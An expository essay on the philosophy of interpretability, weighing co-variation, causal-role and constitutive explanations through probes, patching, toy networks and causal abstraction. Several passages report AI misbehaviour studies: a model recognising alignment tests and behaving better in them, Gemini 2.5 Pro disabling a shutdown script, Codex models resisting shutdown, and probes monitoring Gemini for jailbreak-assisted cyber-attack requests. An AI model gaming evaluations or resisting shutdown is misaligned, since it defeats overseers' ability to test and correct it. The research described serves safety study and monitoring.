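# Grounding and co-variation in neural network interpretability: must an explanation of behaviour identify what realises a feature?

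## Features, circuits and the kinds of dependence between them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the behaviour of neural networks by studying what happens inside them. They often cite a *feature*, a property that the network supposedly represents, such as "this sentence is negated" or "this statement is true". They disagree about what such an explanation must show. One standard requires only that some internal state vary reliably with the behaviour. A stronger one requires that the state be among the causes of the behaviour, and a still stronger one requires the explanation to identify which parts of the network make up the feature. Philosophers of science have long argued over similar choices in biology and psychology, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

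Suppose a researcher gives a language model a few thousand statements, half of them true, and records the model's activations as it processes each one. Using only these activations, she trains a small classifier to separate the true statements from the false ones, and it does well on statements it wasn't trained on. When someone asks the model whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, the model answers "yes" and the classifier outputs "true". Does the researcher know why the model answered "yes"?

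*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes two 2023 studies, one by Azaria and Mitchell and one by Burns and colleagues, which presented evidence that a classifier can recover truth values from a model's internal activity. Azaria and Mitchell described their project as extracting the model's "internal belief". They hoped partly that a mismatch between such a belief and the model's output might expose a lie. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state can carry information about truth without being a belief, because the model may not use that information. The classifier's success is equally consistent with the model answering "yes" because of the activity the classifier picks up and with that activity being a by-product that has no further effect.

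### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

A neural network computes its output from its input in many small arithmetic steps. The numbers it produces along the way are its *activations*. They change with the input, unlike the *weights*, which are fixed by training. The steps are grouped into *layers*, each working on the activations of the layer before.

Most current language models are transformers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers of a transformer as additions to a running total, the *residual stream*. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately. Both add their results to the stream. A *neuron* is a single unit of the feed-forward block. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model used in many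 interpretability experiments, the stream holds 768 numbers at each position and each feed-forward block has 3,072 neurons.

Researchers use the word *feature* both for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, and for the neuron or pattern of activity that represents that property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons and the nodes of circuits among the things called features. A contributor to the forum thread *What is a circuit?* blames early papers for the ambiguity and reports a newer habit of calling the internal state a *latent*. Williams and colleagues recommend an older distinction from the philosophy of mind between the *vehicle*, which is the internal state that does the representing, and the *content*, which is what it represents. Whether a model represents the language of a text is a question about content, and whether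 it does so with a single neuron or a spread-out pattern is a question about the vehicle. It is clearest to keep *feature* for the property, and to say "vehicle" or "content" wherever a reader might confuse the two.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, summarise a much-studied example in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands something over, and it has to supply the recipient's name, Mary. Wang and colleagues had traced this ability to a group of attention heads. Heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on a signal about the repeated name's position, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

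Definitions of a circuit can be very permissive. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a circuit as the minimal computational pathways that a model uses on a task, but its formal definition requires only a graph of variables that leads from the task's inputs to the model's outputs. Every network trivially meets this condition, because the graph can have a single variable that computes the whole function in one step. The existence of a circuit therefore means little. It matters more whether the circuit is small and whether the network actually uses it to produce its behaviour.

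The classifier in the truth example is a *probe*: a small model that researchers train to predict a property from activations. *Decodability* is the degree to which a probe of a stated kind can recover the property. The kind matters because a more powerful probe may recover what a simple one misses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested layer after layer for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. This work produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks, but Barez and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence.

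Unlike probing, *ablation* changes the network. The researcher removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to a value resampled from another input, and checks how the output changes. *Activation patching* replaces an activation from one run with its value from a run on another input. Makelov and colleagues give an example in which the researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores one component's activation, and substitutes it when running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the model continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. A patch can replace a component's whole activation, or only the part that lies along one *direction*, a fixed mixture of units.

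Directions matter because single neurons are often poor units of analysis, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Zhang and colleagues give the standard explanation, which is *superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if it assigns each feature a direction and keeps the directions nearly at right angles. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate model that researchers train to undo superposition. It rewrites a list of activations as approximately a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …, where the f's are directions from a large dictionary and nearly all of the a's are zero on any one input. A researcher can then look up the inputs on which a given a is large and guess what its direction stands for. The direction is a candidate vehicle, and the researcher's label for it is a hypothesis about content that rests, at this stage, on correlation.

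### What varies with what

*Co-variation* means that two things change together over some set of cases, for whatever reason. Barometer readings co-vary with storms, but changing a barometer's reading doesn't cause a storm. In the truth example, co-variation can hold between three different pairs of things.

Co-variation can hold between an activation and a property of the input. A probe measures only this relation. It uses the activations and the researcher's labels of "true" and "false", so the measurement does not include the model's answer.

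Co-variation can also hold between an activation and the output, but this does not show that the activation affects the output. Suppose that a model judges whether statements are true and is right 95% of the time. Any activation that closely follows truth will then also follow the model's answers, even if it has no effect on later computation. The statements the model gets wrong are more informative, because its answers there differ from the truth. But an activation that follows the wrong answers could still be a by-product of whatever produces them.

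A feature also co-varies with the parts that realise it. If a model represents a statement as true, it does so in virtue of the state of some of its neurons. It would be odd to ask whether the feature causes that state or the state causes the feature, because they are not two separate events. An experimenter can alter an activation in layer 10 and see what happens to the output afterwards, but if she alters everything that makes up a feature, any change in the feature happens at the same time.

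### Five kinds of dependence

Co-variation may reflect causation or one of several non-causal relations for which philosophers have separate names.

One thing *causally depends* on another, distinct thing when an intervention on the second changes the first. For example, heating a balloon makes it expand. This is roughly the manipulationist account of causation. Of the four accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), it is the closest to what researchers do when they ablate or patch. Some would make causation part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts an explanation as mechanistic only if it identifies the causal processes that produce a phenomenon, so describing statistical correlations is not enough.

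Properties of one kind *supervene* on properties of another kind when two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, since these supervene on the microphysical properties of the canvas. The copy may still differ in price, and it has a different author.

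Supervenience means that one set of properties cannot vary without another varying too, which makes it stronger than a correlation in a sample, but it doesn't explain anything by itself. The volumes and surface areas of perfect spheres supervene on each other, so the relation can run both ways, which "because" normally does not. *The myth of the myth of supervenience* quotes Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher who had championed supervenience, calling it a "surface" relation. In his view, it is a pattern in how properties vary together, which some deeper dependence may explain.

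The forged El Greco also bears on what a network represents. Whether two networks with identical activations must represent the same things depends on what gives a vehicle its content. Williams and colleagues list several candidates, including its relation to inputs from the environment, to the network's behaviour and to the examples in its training data. If training history helps to determine content, a perfect copy of the activations could lack the original's content, just as a perfect copy of an El Greco lacks his authorship.

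*Constitution* is the non-causal relation between what a whole does and what its parts do. In the balloon example, the rise in temperature came first and caused the expansion. While the balloon expands, the molecules move faster and together press harder on the rubber, and this activity underlies the expansion. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called an explanation by prior causes *etiological* and an explanation by underlying activity *constitutive*. Not every part of a whole belongs in a constitutive explanation. The dye in the rubber, for example, is part of the balloon but is irrelevant to why it grows. According to Craver, Glennan and Povich in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, an entity or activity is constitutively relevant when it is part of the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon. How to establish this is disputed, because scientists test for it with interventions,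 a concept from theories of causation.

*Realisation* is the relation between a role and whatever fills it. On the leading account, one property realises another when it has the causes and effects that define the other. For example, truck drivers can strike by picketing or by following every safety rule so carefully that little work gets done. Either activity fills the role, so striking is *multiply realisable*, meaning that it can have more than one realiser. In a network, the *realiser* of a feature is the particular state or set of parts in virtue of which the feature is present.

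One fact *grounds* another when the second holds in virtue of the first. A heap of sand exists in virtue of the existence of its grains, and no process leads from the grains, once they lie there, to the heap. *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of people who are on strike in virtue of picketing. Picketing is usually only a partial ground, it notes, because the picketers must also work for the company. Constitution and realisation both fit the general description, and it is convenient to treat them as cases of grounding. Philosophers disagree over whether grounding is itself a kind of explanation or a relation that backs explanations, as causation does. On either reading, most of them take it to run in one direction only, unlike supervenience.

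### A network with three hidden units

A very small network is enough to pull these relations apart. Makelov and colleagues constructed one that takes a single number x as input, computes three hidden units from it, and combines them into a single output. The weights from the input to the hidden units are 1, 0 and 1, which gives

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x.

The weights from the hidden units to the output are 0, 2 and 1, so

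output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = 2·0 + x = x.

The network returns whatever number it receives. The feature of interest is the value of the input, and the question is which unit, if any, one should cite to explain the output.

The units h1 and h3 both equal x on every input, so a probe on either recovers x without error. The unit h2 is always zero, so a probe on it can do no better than chance. Since the output also equals x, h1 and h3 both match it on every input, and no amount of observation can distinguish the two units.

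Intervening on h1 and h3 separately shows which one affects the output. When the input is 3, the hidden units are 3, 0 and 3 and the output is 3. Changing h1 alone to 5 leaves the output at 2·0 + 3 = 3. Changing h3 alone to 5 makes the output 2·0 + 5 = 5, which is what the network would have returned for an input of 5. The unit h1 is what Makelov and colleagues call "causally disconnected", while h3 carries the signal.

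The remaining unit, h2, is zero for every input, so it carries no information about the input, but it can still affect the output. Setting h2 alone to 1 changes the output to 2·1 + 3 = 5, and the right setting can even make the output match that of a different input. Makelov and colleagues call h2 "dormant" because it is constant over all inputs but has an effect when set to a value it never takes in normal running. An ordinary patch on h2 would not reveal this effect, because the value copied from another run is also zero.

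| Unit | Value on input x | Can a probe recover x? | Output after setting the unit to 0 | Output after patching in the unit's value from input x′ | Output after setting the unit to any number c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x | Yes, exactly | x | x | x |
| h2 | 0 | No | x | x | x + 2c |
| h3 | x | Yes, exactly | 0 | x′ | c |

So h1 has only the correlations, h2 has only an influence, and h3 has both. Concluding from the two experiments that h3 realises the feature requires a further assumption, that single units are the right parts to look at. Makelov and colleagues warn that the labels are artificial in this toy case. Rotating the hidden layer's axes can give a mixture of h1 and h2 the role of h3 without changing what the network computes. A patch along that mixture also turns the output into x′, which has led to a dispute about what successful patches prove. Makelov and colleagues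 add that in a real language model such a rotation would have to combine activations from different components, so the labels there are harder to dismiss as a choice of description.

Suppose a second network has two units in place of h3, each holding x/2 and feeding the output with weight 1. The output would be x/2 + x/2 = x, the same as before. Together, the two units would fill the causal role that h3 fills alone in the original network, which is to carry the value of the input to the output.

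Three positions differ over how much of this an explanation must capture. On the co-variation view, citing a feature explains behaviour when an internal state varies reliably with both the feature and the behaviour over the cases of interest, so h1 is as good as h3. On the causal-role view, the state must also change the behaviour in the appropriate way under intervention, but either one unit or a pair of units can fill the role. On the constitutive view, the explanation is incomplete until it identifies the parts whose activity makes up the feature, so the two networks need different explanations even though their outputs are identical.

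## The view that reliable co-variation is enough

A barometer is useful to a sailor if its reading falls before storms, and stays up otherwise, in the waters where she sails. The reading doesn't have to cause the storms. People who think that co-variation is enough view features in a network the same way, so they consider h1 in the three-unit network a good guide to the output.

Reliable co-variation is enough for many uses of interpretability. A company that runs a language model may want to know whether a user is asking for help with an attack, or whether the model is lying. It can check a detector's answers against known examples, and the detector is good enough if it is right on the inputs it will be used on. Requiring it to track a cause of the model's behaviour as well would rule out good detectors for no gain. For misuse, the requirement is irrelevant, because the company wants to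 detect a property of the user's request, and the request is dangerous whatever the model does with it.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the work on the three-unit network, leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, which he called a "really simple, really boring technique" that works.

### Probes that monitor Gemini

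*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. The findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. Google could have a second language model read every prompt, but this might double the cost if that model were as capable as the first. A probe uses activations that Gemini computes anyway, so it adds only a little arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues put its cost at less than one ten-thousandth of a language-model classifier's.

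Gemini produces a list of activations for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probe takes these lists from a single layer in the middle of the model. In the simplest design, it multiplies each list by a fixed set of weights to give the token a score, and then averages the scores:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n,

where xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, w is the set of weights and n is the number of tokens. Training adjusts w, together with a constant offset, to separate prompts with the label "attack" from prompts with the label "harmless". If the score of a new prompt exceeds a threshold, Google can step in before Gemini answers.

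Averaging over a whole prompt works badly when the prompt is long, because one harmful sentence barely changes the average. Users can submit about a million tokens at once, including whole code repositories. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. They trained it only on short prompts, because training a comparable probe on long ones cost 22 times as much.

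The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. To choose the threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. The test prompts differed in kind from the training and validation prompts. The table compares two of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they instructed to classify the same prompts.

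| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged as attacks** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary requests with very long code | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Security conversations over several turns | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
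| Short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks within very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks altered with known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks hidden in a story | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Overall, the selected probe does about as well as the language model. Kramár and colleagues report weighted errors of 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for the model, with wide error bars. The probe is better at catching attacks in long prompts and much worse at catching attacks hidden in stories. Even its lowest error rate, 0.7%, would produce 7,000 false alarms in a million harmless requests. The researchers therefore combined the two classifiers. They used the probe's result alone when its score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of prompts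 were sent on, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the error bars are again wide.

This procedure does not show what Gemini does with the information that the probe reads. The researchers did not alter Gemini's activations to see whether its answers changed. They fixed the problem with long prompts by changing how the probe combines its scores, without a new theory of the model. This is good evidence that co-variation can support a useful monitor. But the qualification about "the inputs it will meet" is important, because the averaging probe caught 86% of short attacks and less than 1% of those in long prompts.

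### Pragmatic interpretability

Nanda and colleagues (2025) also defend this style of work in general terms in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where they explain why they gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now recommend choosing a goal that matters for the safety of future AI systems (a "North Star") and tracking progress towards it with a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models. They advise researchers to try the simplest methods first and add complexity only when those fail. Barez and colleagues list this pragmatic interpretability as one of six current orientations in the field.

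The change came partly from disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. The reconstructions improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful for a given purpose. Nanda and colleagues say they learned far more from concrete tasks. For example, they had predicted that a probe built on an autoencoder's directions would work better on unfamiliar inputs, but it mostly didn't.

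Nanda and colleagues take their main example of success from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. A team led by Jack Lindsey used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Lindsey's team had a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals, and Nanda and colleagues conclude that partial understanding was enough. They add that the direction might include something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have produced the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt this happened here but say researchers must check for it.

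Subtracting a direction is an intervention, so this example goes beyond co-variation. Pragmatic interpretability is a view about how to judge research, and it allows any method that does well on a good proxy task. If the task is detection, a correlation may be enough.

Nanda and colleagues discuss explanation more explicitly in an appendix to the statement, where they classify research by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims to understand or explain the model's behaviour. They reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that does both. This excludes probes that monitor misuse, because they use internals for another purpose.

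The modest version of this view is that reliable co-variation is enough for prediction and monitoring, and the Gemini results support it. The strong version is that reliable co-variation is also enough for explanation, so that a researcher who has found an activation that varies with refusal knows why the model refuses. A good monitor doesn't establish the strong version, whose defenders would have to argue that explaining behaviour only requires finding such regularities.

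### Concepts as what an interpreter can detect

Two positions in the philosophy of science seem to support the view that reliable co-variation is enough. Instrumentalists treat a theory as a tool for predicting observations and set aside whether the unobservable things it mentions exist. Under Bas van Fraassen's related *constructive empiricism*, a scientist may accept a theory because it is right about everything observable, without believing the rest. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this to sparse autoencoders. A researcher can use an autoencoder's directions to predict and control a model without claiming that they are the concepts the model really uses.

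Joshi and colleagues also borrow the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an *affordance*, which is something that an environment makes possible for a particular agent. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Someone who can only look at the filings, weigh them and pick them up will not find the difference, but someone with a magnet can. Similarly, what an interpreter can discover in a network depends on how she can interact with it. If the sentiment and the topic of her texts always change together, she cannot tell whether she has found a sentiment feature or a topic feature. On this view, a concept is a stable distinction that some available interaction reveals, and the interpreter need not assume that the network also has a hidden list of true concepts.

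If interpreters could only observe a network, a defender of the strong claim could conclude that an activation which varies reliably with a behaviour is as good an explanation as anyone can have. Observation alone cannot distinguish h1 from h3 in the three-unit network, just as it cannot distinguish the two filings without a magnet. But researchers can also patch and ablate, which is enough to tell the two units apart, so the conclusion does not follow for them.

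Constructive empiricism has the same limit. The result of an ablation is as observable as any other output, so an account that gets it wrong is wrong about something observable. The pragmatism of William James and John Dewey does not support the strong claim either. Joshi and colleagues summarise that tradition as counting two theories as equivalent when they yield the same predictions and the same interventions. The theory that h1 produces the output and the theory that h3 produces it give the same predictions for every ordinary run of the network, but they yield different interventions.

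### Refusal and the common cause

Joshi and colleagues use a three-rung ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl to separate claims about what varies together from claims about what would happen under a change. The rungs are *association*, *intervention* and *counterfactual*, and evidence from one rung is not enough by itself to answer a question on a higher one. Their example is a language model that refuses some prompts and complies with others. Here y is 1 when the model refuses and 0 when it complies, and h is some internal state.

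- **Association.** Does h help to predict refusal? It does if p(y | h) ≠ p(y), meaning that the probability of refusal given h differs from its overall probability. A positive result shows that refusal is decodable from this layer. It doesn't show that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there.
- **Intervention.** Does setting h to a chosen value h′ change how often the model refuses? Researchers write this as p(y | do(h := h′)), where "do" means that they impose the value and let the rest of the network run as usual. A positive result shows that intervening on h changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that h is the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks.
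- **Counterfactual.** Take one particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. Would the model have refused it if h had been different? A positive answer concerns that run alone.

Ordinary patching reruns the same prompt with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues place it on the intervention rung rather than the counterfactual rung, because a counterfactual also requires a model of which other quantities should stay fixed.

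The strong claim is an attempt to answer a "why" question with evidence from the association rung. Joshi and colleagues object that an earlier layer may encode another concept that causes both the activation and the refusal. Two very simple networks illustrate this. In both, an early layer computes u, which is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and half of the prompts are harmful.

In network A, u determines h, and h determines refusal:

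h = u, y = h.

In network B, u determines each of them separately:

h = u, y = u.

In both networks, u, h and y are equal on every prompt. A probe that reads h therefore predicts refusal perfectly in each, with p(y = 1 | h = 1) = 1 and p(y = 1 | h = 0) = 0. Now suppose that a researcher sets h to 0 on every prompt. Network A stops refusing altogether, while network B still refuses every harmful prompt, which is half of them:

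p(y = 1 | do(h := 0)) = 0 in network A and 0.5 in network B.

The fact that h is 1 is not why network B refuses, even though h varies with refusal as reliably as anything could. The state h is like the sailor's barometer, which falls before a storm because low pressure produces both the reading and the storm.

This objection requires a route from the early layer to the output that avoids h. If h were the whole residual stream after some layer, at every position in the text, an ordinary transformer would have no such route, because the later layers receive no other input. But many probes read a single direction, and the rest of the stream can carry u past it. To find out whether a real probe reads a state like the one in network A or the one in network B, researchers have to remove the information and see whether the behaviour changes.

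Like supervenience, the strong claim also gives no way to tell which of two things explains the other. If h explained refusal merely by varying with it, refusal would explain h equally well, even though the model computes h before it produces any answer.

Interpretability papers often leave room for this confusion. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed. In a typical case, a paper reports a probing result with a verb such as "encodes". As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, this wording may follow a convention of the field, so the figure is better evidence of the risk of misreading than of how many findings are wrong.

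### The pragmatist's reply

A pragmatist can accept the objection and ask how much it matters in practice. A monitor that reads h works equally well in both networks as long as u still drives both h and refusal. The difference matters when something disturbs one branch without the other. Further training might change how network B refuses while leaving h alone, or an engineer might suppress h to stop network B's refusals and find that it still refuses. An operator who only wants a monitor can test for the disturbances she expects and retrain the probe when its error rate rises.

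When the aim is to explain, Nanda and colleagues don't rely on correlation either. They say that researchers can use a proxy task to test understanding directly, by deriving a falsifiable prediction from their hypothesis and checking it. For instance, if a single direction mediates refusal, ablating it should make the model comply with harmful requests. Network B would fail that test. Nanda and colleagues also think such tests should involve the model's behaviour. They consider the claim that an autoencoder's direction is "causally meaningful" and appears to represent awareness of being tested to be weak evidence. They would rather see that steering along a direction derived from prompts about evaluation makes the model more likely to resort to blackmail.

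Anyone who replies this way gives up the strong claim, since they require an intervention before a correlation can count as an explanation, but they don't have to accept that the explanation must identify parts of the network. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through maths problems on a computer, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They found a cause of the behaviour by changing the instructions, without examining the model's activations. The explanation may not cover other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

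Joshi and colleagues still object that success on a proxy task is informative only if the method has picked out structure that also matters outside the task. Otherwise, another internal explanation might account for the same success but fail in the cases that matter. They want researchers to state in advance the assumptions under which a result should carry over, so that they know what to check and what kind of failure to expect.

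Nanda and colleagues recognise that a proxy can mislead. They describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem when they used an automated search to find prompts that would get past Gemini's defences. Their scoring rule counted a missing response as a success, so the search sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers. They noticed this and changed the rule.

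Nanda and colleagues recommend similar vigilance in general. They advise researchers to try the method on a different distribution, look for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, and replace the proxy if they do. This is reasonable advice for a monitor whose operator can collect new examples and measure its errors. It offers less assurance about the future models that ultimately concern the team, because by the team's own account researchers can rarely study those models directly.

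## The view that causal role explains, whatever fills it

Networks A and B refuse exactly the same prompts, and we can distinguish them only by intervening on h. Anyone who thinks this difference matters to the explanation of a refusal accepts that explanation requires more than co-variation. On the causal-role view, some internal state must carry the feature's value and affect the behaviour in the appropriate way, but the explanation is the same whatever that state is made of.

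### Explanation by what makes a difference

The view rests on *interventionism*, an account of causal explanation. The philosopher James Woodward set out its best-known version in 2003. Interventionism holds that we explain an outcome by citing something that makes a difference to it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, add that a good explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different and, at least in principle, gives some control over the outcome.

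In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) define X as a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable stays fixed. The relation runs one way, so changing Y does not change X.

Under this definition, h3 in the three-unit network is a direct cause of the output and h1 is not. The dormant unit h2 also qualifies, but it never varies in normal running, so it can't explain why the network returns 3 on one occasion and 5 on another. Explaining behaviour by a feature requires a state that both affects the output and carries information about the input.

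### Harding's three conditions

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding joined these two requirements to a third in a 2023 paper on language processing. In the version that Geiger, Harding and Icard use, a vehicle R represents a property P in the context of a task when it meets three conditions:

- information: R bears information about P;
- use: the system uses this information to perform the task;
- misrepresentation: it is possible for R to misrepresent P.

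The first condition is easy to meet. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, an observer could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) pairs each condition with an experiment. For example, a model choosing between "is" and "are" might have a pattern of activity that represents whether the subject is plural. If a probe can predict the subject's number from the pattern, that is evidence of information. If the model makes more mistakes after a researcher removes this information, that is evidence of use. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher takes cases where the model chose the wrong verb and changes the activations to bring the probe's output closer to the true label. If the model then chooses the right verb,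 the original state probably had the number wrong.

Researchers have mostly tested the second condition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses Othello-GPT, a network trained on games of Othello. Probes can decode from its activations whether each square of the board is black, white or blank, but the network might not use the information they decode. Researchers therefore edited those activations, and the network's output changed as it should for the altered board. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes a similar test for truth, which is to push the activations in the direction of falsity and see whether the model's answers get worse. This experiment is still needed for the model that says Canberra is the capital of Australia.

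The third condition is more controversial. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* treats it as redundant for its own purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it outright. The usual reason for including it is that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. The 2025 paper argues that neither explains anything by itself, so the condition should not be part of a test of whether something is a representation.

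The three conditions together still leave "uses this information" rather vague. A network might use the subject's grammatical number to choose a verb, to choose a pronoun or to do something irrelevant to either. Saying which role a state fills requires describing the whole computation it takes part in.

### When an algorithm describes a network

The theory of *causal abstraction* compares two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its units and whose rules come from its weights. An algorithm is also a causal model, provided we can say what it means to change a step. In what follows, L (for low-level) is the network and H (for high-level) is the algorithm.

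Run(L) is the complete list of values that the variables of L take when it runs. An intervention i overrides some of the rules, most simply by fixing a variable at a constant, and Lᵢ is the network with those rules overridden. The comparison then needs two maps. The map τ (tau) turns a list of low-level values into a list of high-level values, and ω (omega) turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network, in the sense that Geiger, Harding and Icard call an *exact transformation*, if

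τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. A researcher can change the network, run it and translate the result. Alternatively, she can translate the change and run the algorithm. Both routes have to end at the same values. Feeding in an input counts as an intervention, so the condition includes ordinary runs as well as experiments.

According to early accounts, a physical system carries out a computation as long as its sequence of states can be mapped onto the computation's. Critics showed that this requirement was far too easy to satisfy. The condition above is harder to meet because it also concerns what the system would do if someone interfered with it.

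The maps usually come from grouping variables. Each high-level variable gets a set of low-level variables and a function that maps each relevant state of that set to a high-level value. The sets do not overlap, and together with the functions they make up the alignment map. The high-level description omits any low-level variable that is not in a set. If the resulting τ and ω satisfy the condition, H is a *constructive abstraction* of L.

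### A network that compares two comparisons

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Humans and chimpanzees can learn to do this, while pigeons have not succeeded.

Let the first pair be shapes, with 1 for a circle and 0 for a square, and let the second pair be faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. The obvious algorithm takes the four inputs A1 to A4 and computes three further values:

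B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, and 0 otherwise,

B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, and 0 otherwise,

C = 1 if B1 = B2, and 0 otherwise.

The answer is "yes" when C is 1.

The network has four inputs x1 to x4, two hidden layers of four units each, and an output y. It uses the function ReLU(n), which returns n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. The first hidden layer has two units for the shapes and two for the faces:

p1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), p2 = ReLU(x2 − x1),

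q1 = ReLU(x3 − x4), q2 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

The second hidden layer compares the two pairs and also keeps track of how much each pair differs:

k1 = ReLU(p1 + p2 − q1 − q2), k2 = ReLU(q1 + q2 − p1 − p2),

k3 = ReLU(p1 + p2), k4 = ReLU(q1 + q2).

The output is

y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4),

and the answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if it is positive. Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two weights as 0.99 without the minus sign, evidently by mistake. With positive weights, the output would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, which is a "no" where the correct answer is "yes". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a formula for a larger version of the network in which these terms have a minus sign.

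The alignment map groups p1 and p2 under B1, which is 1 when they are equal and 0 when they aren't. It groups q1 and q2 under B2 in the same way, and y corresponds to C. The units k1 to k4 have no counterpart in the algorithm.

Suppose the first input is two circles, a smile and a frown, or (1, 1, 1, 0). The shapes match, so p1 and p2 are both 0. The faces don't, so q1 is 1. As a result, k2 and k4 are 1 and y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is "no". The second input is a square, a circle and two smiles, or (0, 1, 1, 1). Here p2 is 1 and the face units are both 0, so k1 and k3 are 1. Again y is 0.01 and the answer is "no".

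An *interchange intervention* is activation patching used to make this kind of comparison. The researcher runs the network on the first input but gives p1 and p2 the values they had on the second. She also runs the algorithm on the first input, with B1 set to the value it had on the second.

| Run | p1, p2 | q1, q2 | k1, k2, k3, k4 | y | Network | B1, B2 | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
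| First input | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No | 1, 0 | No |
| Second input | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No | 0, 1 | No |
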